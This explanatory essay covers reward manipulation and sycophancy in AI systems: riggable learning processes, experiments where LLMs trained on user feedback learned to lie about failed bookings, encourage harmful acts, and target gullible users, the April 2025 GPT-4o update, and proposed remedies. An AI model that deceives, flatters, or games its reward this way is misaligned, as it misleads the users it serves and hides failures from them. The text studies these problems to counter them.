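P(R | h, ρ) = Σ P(R | μ, η) P(μ | h)

The sum runs over the possible environments μ. The rule η gives the probability of each reward function in each environment, and P(μ | h) is the agent's belief about which environment it is in.

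Armstrong and colleagues illustrate the difference with a child who asks one parent for career advice and accepts the answer. Becoming a banker is worth 10 under the banker's reward function, and becoming a doctor is worth 1 under the doctor's. If the child knows that the parents agree, but not which career they favour, asking either one reveals a fact and the process is uninfluenceable. But if the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", it can choose its career by choosing which parent to ask. It will ask the mother even if doing so carries a penalty of 1 under both reward functions, because that leaves it with 9, compared with 1 for asking the father. Yet if either function were fixed in advance, asking the father would score higher, by 10 to 9 under the banker's function and 1 to 0 under the doctor's.

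A process can be unriggable and still open to manipulation. In another of their examples, an agent is rewarded for winning at chess, and a coin toss decides whether it plays white or black. Before the toss, the agent may choose to be rewarded for its opponent's win instead. The chance of being rewarded for a white win is one half either way, so the choice doesn't change the average reward function. The agent still switches, because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

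*Rigging is a form of wireheading*, an essay that Armstrong and colleagues cite, describes a case closer to a chatbot. A bot guards the private part of a forum and earns reward for admitting users who have a right to enter. It checks this by asking for a password. If the bot can send only that question, it learns something about the user from each answer. If it can send any message, it earns the most reward by telling everyone the password and admitting them when they type it back. The bot does this without altering its reward, by changing whether users know the password, which it was supposed to find out.

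An agent with an uninfluenceable learning process can't gain by manipulating what it learns, and its best policy never accepts a loss that is certain under every candidate reward function. But what it learns can still be wrong, since the agent will learn any bad advice the mother gives.

An uninfluenceable process is less flexible. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a process people can modify while the agent runs will almost certainly be riggable, so designers have to settle a great deal in advance, including what counts as "asking" and as "a parent". Silver and Sutton's answer to bad reward functions was that people would correct them along the way, but an uninfluenceable process gives up that freedom.

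### Training on simulated users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what a language model learns from user feedback. The starting model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and gave the equivalent of a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. After each round of conversations, the researchers used KTO, the method that the Qwen team later adapted for coding sessions, to train the model on the best- and worst-rated ones. The updated model then held the next round.

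In one setting, the user wanted to book a ticket but couldn't see that the booking tool had returned an error. Users disliked hearing about the error, so the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, to carry on as if nothing had happened, or to talk the user out of the trip. In a therapy setting, users who wanted to take drugs or commit violence gave encouragement good ratings, so the model learned to encourage them. With users who asked about politics, it learned to agree strongly with even the most extreme views.

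The fourth setting comes closest to changing what a person wants. Users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who went ahead enjoyed it and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The model therefore learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users went ahead. Williams and colleagues call this set-up unrealistic. But harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds across the four settings, and Google's Gemma-2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters, learned it too.

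The researchers then changed the therapy users so that only 2 per cent still rewarded harmful encouragement. Those users' background descriptions included hints that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage them and to give everyone else proper advice. Even a group this small matters because the model can earn more reward by treating it differently. If 98 users in 100 reward good advice and two reward harmful encouragement, a model that treats everyone alike can earn at most 98 points, while one that recognises the two can earn all 100, but only by giving them the harmful encouragement.

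Two remedies disappointed the researchers:

- They mixed ordinary safety data into the training, up to 75 per cent of the total. This barely reduced the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations, but it improved the model's scores on public safety tests, so the model looked safer than it was.
- They had GPT-4o mini read the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. They tried a general instruction, a written constitution, a five-point harm scale, and using the rejected conversations as bad examples. Filtering often helped, but no version clearly won. In the booking setting it stopped the lies, and the model learned to steer users away from booking instead, which is harder to detect.

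These results come from small 2024 models and simulated users. For evidence from real people, Williams and colleagues cite a study by Wen and colleagues from the same year. In that study, RLHF led models to mislead outside annotators about factual and coding questions.

### When the model can't tell users apart

The gullible users in that experiment were identifiable. In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) examined what a model learns when what each user wants is hidden from it. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on conversations with simulated users, using each user's final emotional state as the reward. They varied only the share of users who privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong, which is 24.6 per cent in the standard version of the training environment.

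The test used 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe something they did and ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had already judged half of the posters to be at fault. Before training, the model told 34 per cent of those posters that they weren't in the wrong, without naming any fault. This rate rose by 3 to 4 percentage points for every 10-point increase in the percentage of validation-seekers in the training mix. It did not change when the mix included none.

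The model also cleared more of the posters who weren't at fault, up from 61 per cent to between 67 and 78 with the standard mix. It could still tell the two groups apart, but it had lowered its bar for everyone. The researchers separate these effects with a measure of discrimination from signal-detection theory:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here H is the share of blameless posters the model clears, F is the share of at-fault posters it clears, and z converts each share into standard deviations on a bell curve. With H at 0.61 and F at 0.34, d′ is 0.28 + 0.41 = 0.69. A model that clears 75 per cent of blameless posters and 49 per cent of at-fault ones has almost the same d′, 0.70, but clears many more people. In the experiment, d′ stayed level or rose slightly as the threshold for clearing a poster fell.

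A model can earn more reward by applying a lower standard, even if most users don't ask for it. Suppose a quarter of users give 1 for being cleared and 0 for criticism, while the rest give 0.6 either way. Clearing everyone earns 0.7 on average, and criticising everyone earns 0.45. To change this, users who want candour would have to score flattery lower. In the actual training, the model rarely tried criticism, so there were few chances to reward it.

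Asking for honesty made little difference. The share of at-fault posters the model cleared rose by 11 points among those who asked to be told if they were wrong, and by 13 among those who made no request. When Zhang and colleagues stated each user's goal during training, the model mostly targeted particular users, as in the 2024 experiment. It cleared at least 96 per cent of posters who wanted validation, whether or not they were at fault, and became stricter with the others. The study used simulated users and one small model, apart from a partial repeat with a Llama model.

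### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

By then, OpenAI had run into a similar problem with real users. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers use the term sycophancy for this tendency to please or agree with the user at the expense of good judgment.

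OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. Its follow-up, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025), gave more detail. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

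Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were mostly concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. The release process had no test for it. The other automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response than to the testers' concerns, and later called this the wrong decision.

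By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. It promised to test for sycophancy before releases, to give more weight to hands-on testing, and to let volunteers try some updates early. It also promised to block a release over bad behaviour even when user trials look good.

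The episode fits the lower bar that Zhang and colleagues later measured, because the model became more agreeable by default. But OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and neither account includes an experiment that isolates the effect of the thumbs ratings.

### Sycophancy in 2026

A model is often right to agree with a user, so a useful test has to count only inappropriate agreement. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) wrote 3,298 messages that encourage agreement with a doubtful claim, and used another model to judge whether the model being tested should have challenged the claim in each case. Across 14 models, the newest of which were GPT-5.2, Claude 4.6 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the rate of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18 to 47.88 per cent, with some Claude models close to zero. The messages were designed to invite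 agreement, so these are not rates for ordinary conversations.

Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the message made all 14 models give in more often, by 7 points on average. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for the older GPT-4o mini. Without profiles, the models gave in to 34 per cent of messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement and 14 per cent of messages from users who seemed open to it.

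Such figures depend on the automated judge. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), an audit of another sycophancy benchmark, relays a concern that developers of these tests often don't check their judges against human opinion. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did, and their judge agreed with the human majority on 92 per cent of 299 examples.

People seem to like being flattered, which matters if their ratings become the reward. Lee's Korean article *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가* (2026) describes a Stanford study published in *Science* in March 2026. In an experiment with 2,405 people, a single conversation with a flattering AI left participants surer that they were right and less willing to apologise. They also trusted that AI more and were more eager to use it again. *Проучване*, a report in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa on an earlier version of the study, gives an example of the flattery. Someone who couldn't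 find a bin in a park had tied a bag of rubbish to a tree branch. Most human readers criticised this, while GPT-4o praised the intention to clean up.

Most sycophancy may not come from human ratings, though. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models on three benchmarks after each stage of training. By the end of supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, each model already had at least 92 per cent of the sycophancy score it would have after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. These models learned from fixed collections of preferred and rejected answers, not from users' live reactions, so the result doesn't contradict the experiments with simulated users. It does mean that replacing the raters would leave much of the problem in place.

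### Better judges

Expert ratings help mainly against flattery. An outsider who reads about the quarrel over the jigsaw gets no pleasure from hearing that the owner was right. Williams and colleagues add that a model usually knows nothing about the annotator who will judge it, so it can't exploit that person's weaknesses. In one real case, OpenAI's expert testers noticed something that users' ratings missed.

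The data that developers collect also provides some indirect evidence. Bhattacharjee and colleagues looked at comparisons where a user had made an invalid moral claim. In Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers, the more agreeable answer won 23.4 percentage points more often than the less agreeable one. In Community Alignment, which recruits annotators across five countries, the less agreeable answer won 2.3 points more often. But the two datasets contain different conversations, and Community Alignment's annotators weren't chosen as experts.

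An outside judge's ratings can still reflect the user's wishes. Zhang and colleagues replaced the emotional reward with a rating from a model that wasn't told what the user wanted. Raising the share of validation-seekers from 0 to 50 per cent then increased the clearance rate for at-fault posters who asked for honesty by 13.1 points, compared with 17.4 under the emotional reward. The rater had access to the user's pleased or annoyed replies, which probably explains why so much of the effect remained. Hiding those replies might help, but Zhang and colleagues didn't test that.

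Delayed judgment fixes mistakes that come to light, such as the dirty mugs at the back of the cupboard. OpenAI promised in its first account to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction, but reported no results. There are reasons to doubt that this would stop flattery. Participants in the Stanford experiment wanted to return to the AI that had flattered them, so a later rating could reward it again. In the smoking example, the later ratings were what taught the model to leave out the drawbacks. And a wait does nothing about changed wants, since it gives the robot the whole summer to work on its owner. (MONA's short horizon removes that incentive, at the cost of ignoring results.)

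Using several judges reduces mistakes that they make independently. If a bad answer has an independent 20 per cent chance of fooling each of three judges, it has a 10.4 per cent chance of fooling a majority. If all three share a weakness, the chance stays at 20 per cent, and training tends to produce answers that exploit such shared weaknesses. The filtering experiment, in which a conversation had to please the user and get past a second model, is the closest to a direct test, and its results were mixed.

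Language models used as judges can also introduce a preference for agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a model write grading guides for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. One guide rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". They trained a small Llama model with guides for 20 such values, and again with guides favouring the opposite of each. After 1,000 steps, training with the first set led to inappropriate agreement in 39.9 per cent of replies, compared with 36.9 per cent for the opposite set. The researchers had picked values likely to show the effect. With 20 random values, the differences went in both directions.

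The most ambitious remedy is to ask whether the person would still approve on reflection. Someone could show the owner the cupboard, her brother's side of the quarrel and a record of the robot's remarks, then ask whether she stands by her presses. This should expose mistakes and some flattery. It works less well once the robot has changed what she wants, because she would judge by her new preferences, including her liking for toys on the floor.

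Armstrong and colleagues suggest a way round this. Suppose that in an hour someone will write the agent's reward function on paper and seal it in an envelope. An agent that maximises whatever is in the envelope has a reason to do the writing itself. Their agent would instead maximise what the person would have written if nobody had switched the agent on. It can still tamper with the envelope, but gains nothing by it, so the process is uninfluenceable.

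They tested the same principle in a grid of 12 squares, using the career example and treating the mother's answer as correct. When both parents would say "doctor", the ordinary agent avoided asking and chose the banker's money, earning a true reward of −0.1, while the counterfactual agent earned 0.9. When the parents' answers were independent, the agents earned 2.45 and 5.0 respectively. This shows that the mathematics works when the designer can specify exactly what would have happened otherwise. The Williams and Zhang experiments did not include a similar test on a language model.

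In a real house, nobody can open the envelope from a world without the robot, so the agent would have to estimate its contents. The owner in that imagined world also misses anything useful the robot could have taught her. If the robot discovered that the paint on the toys was toxic, the real owner would want its warning to change her mind. Armstrong and colleagues leave for later research the question of whether a learning process could be almost unriggable and still let people modify it as they go.
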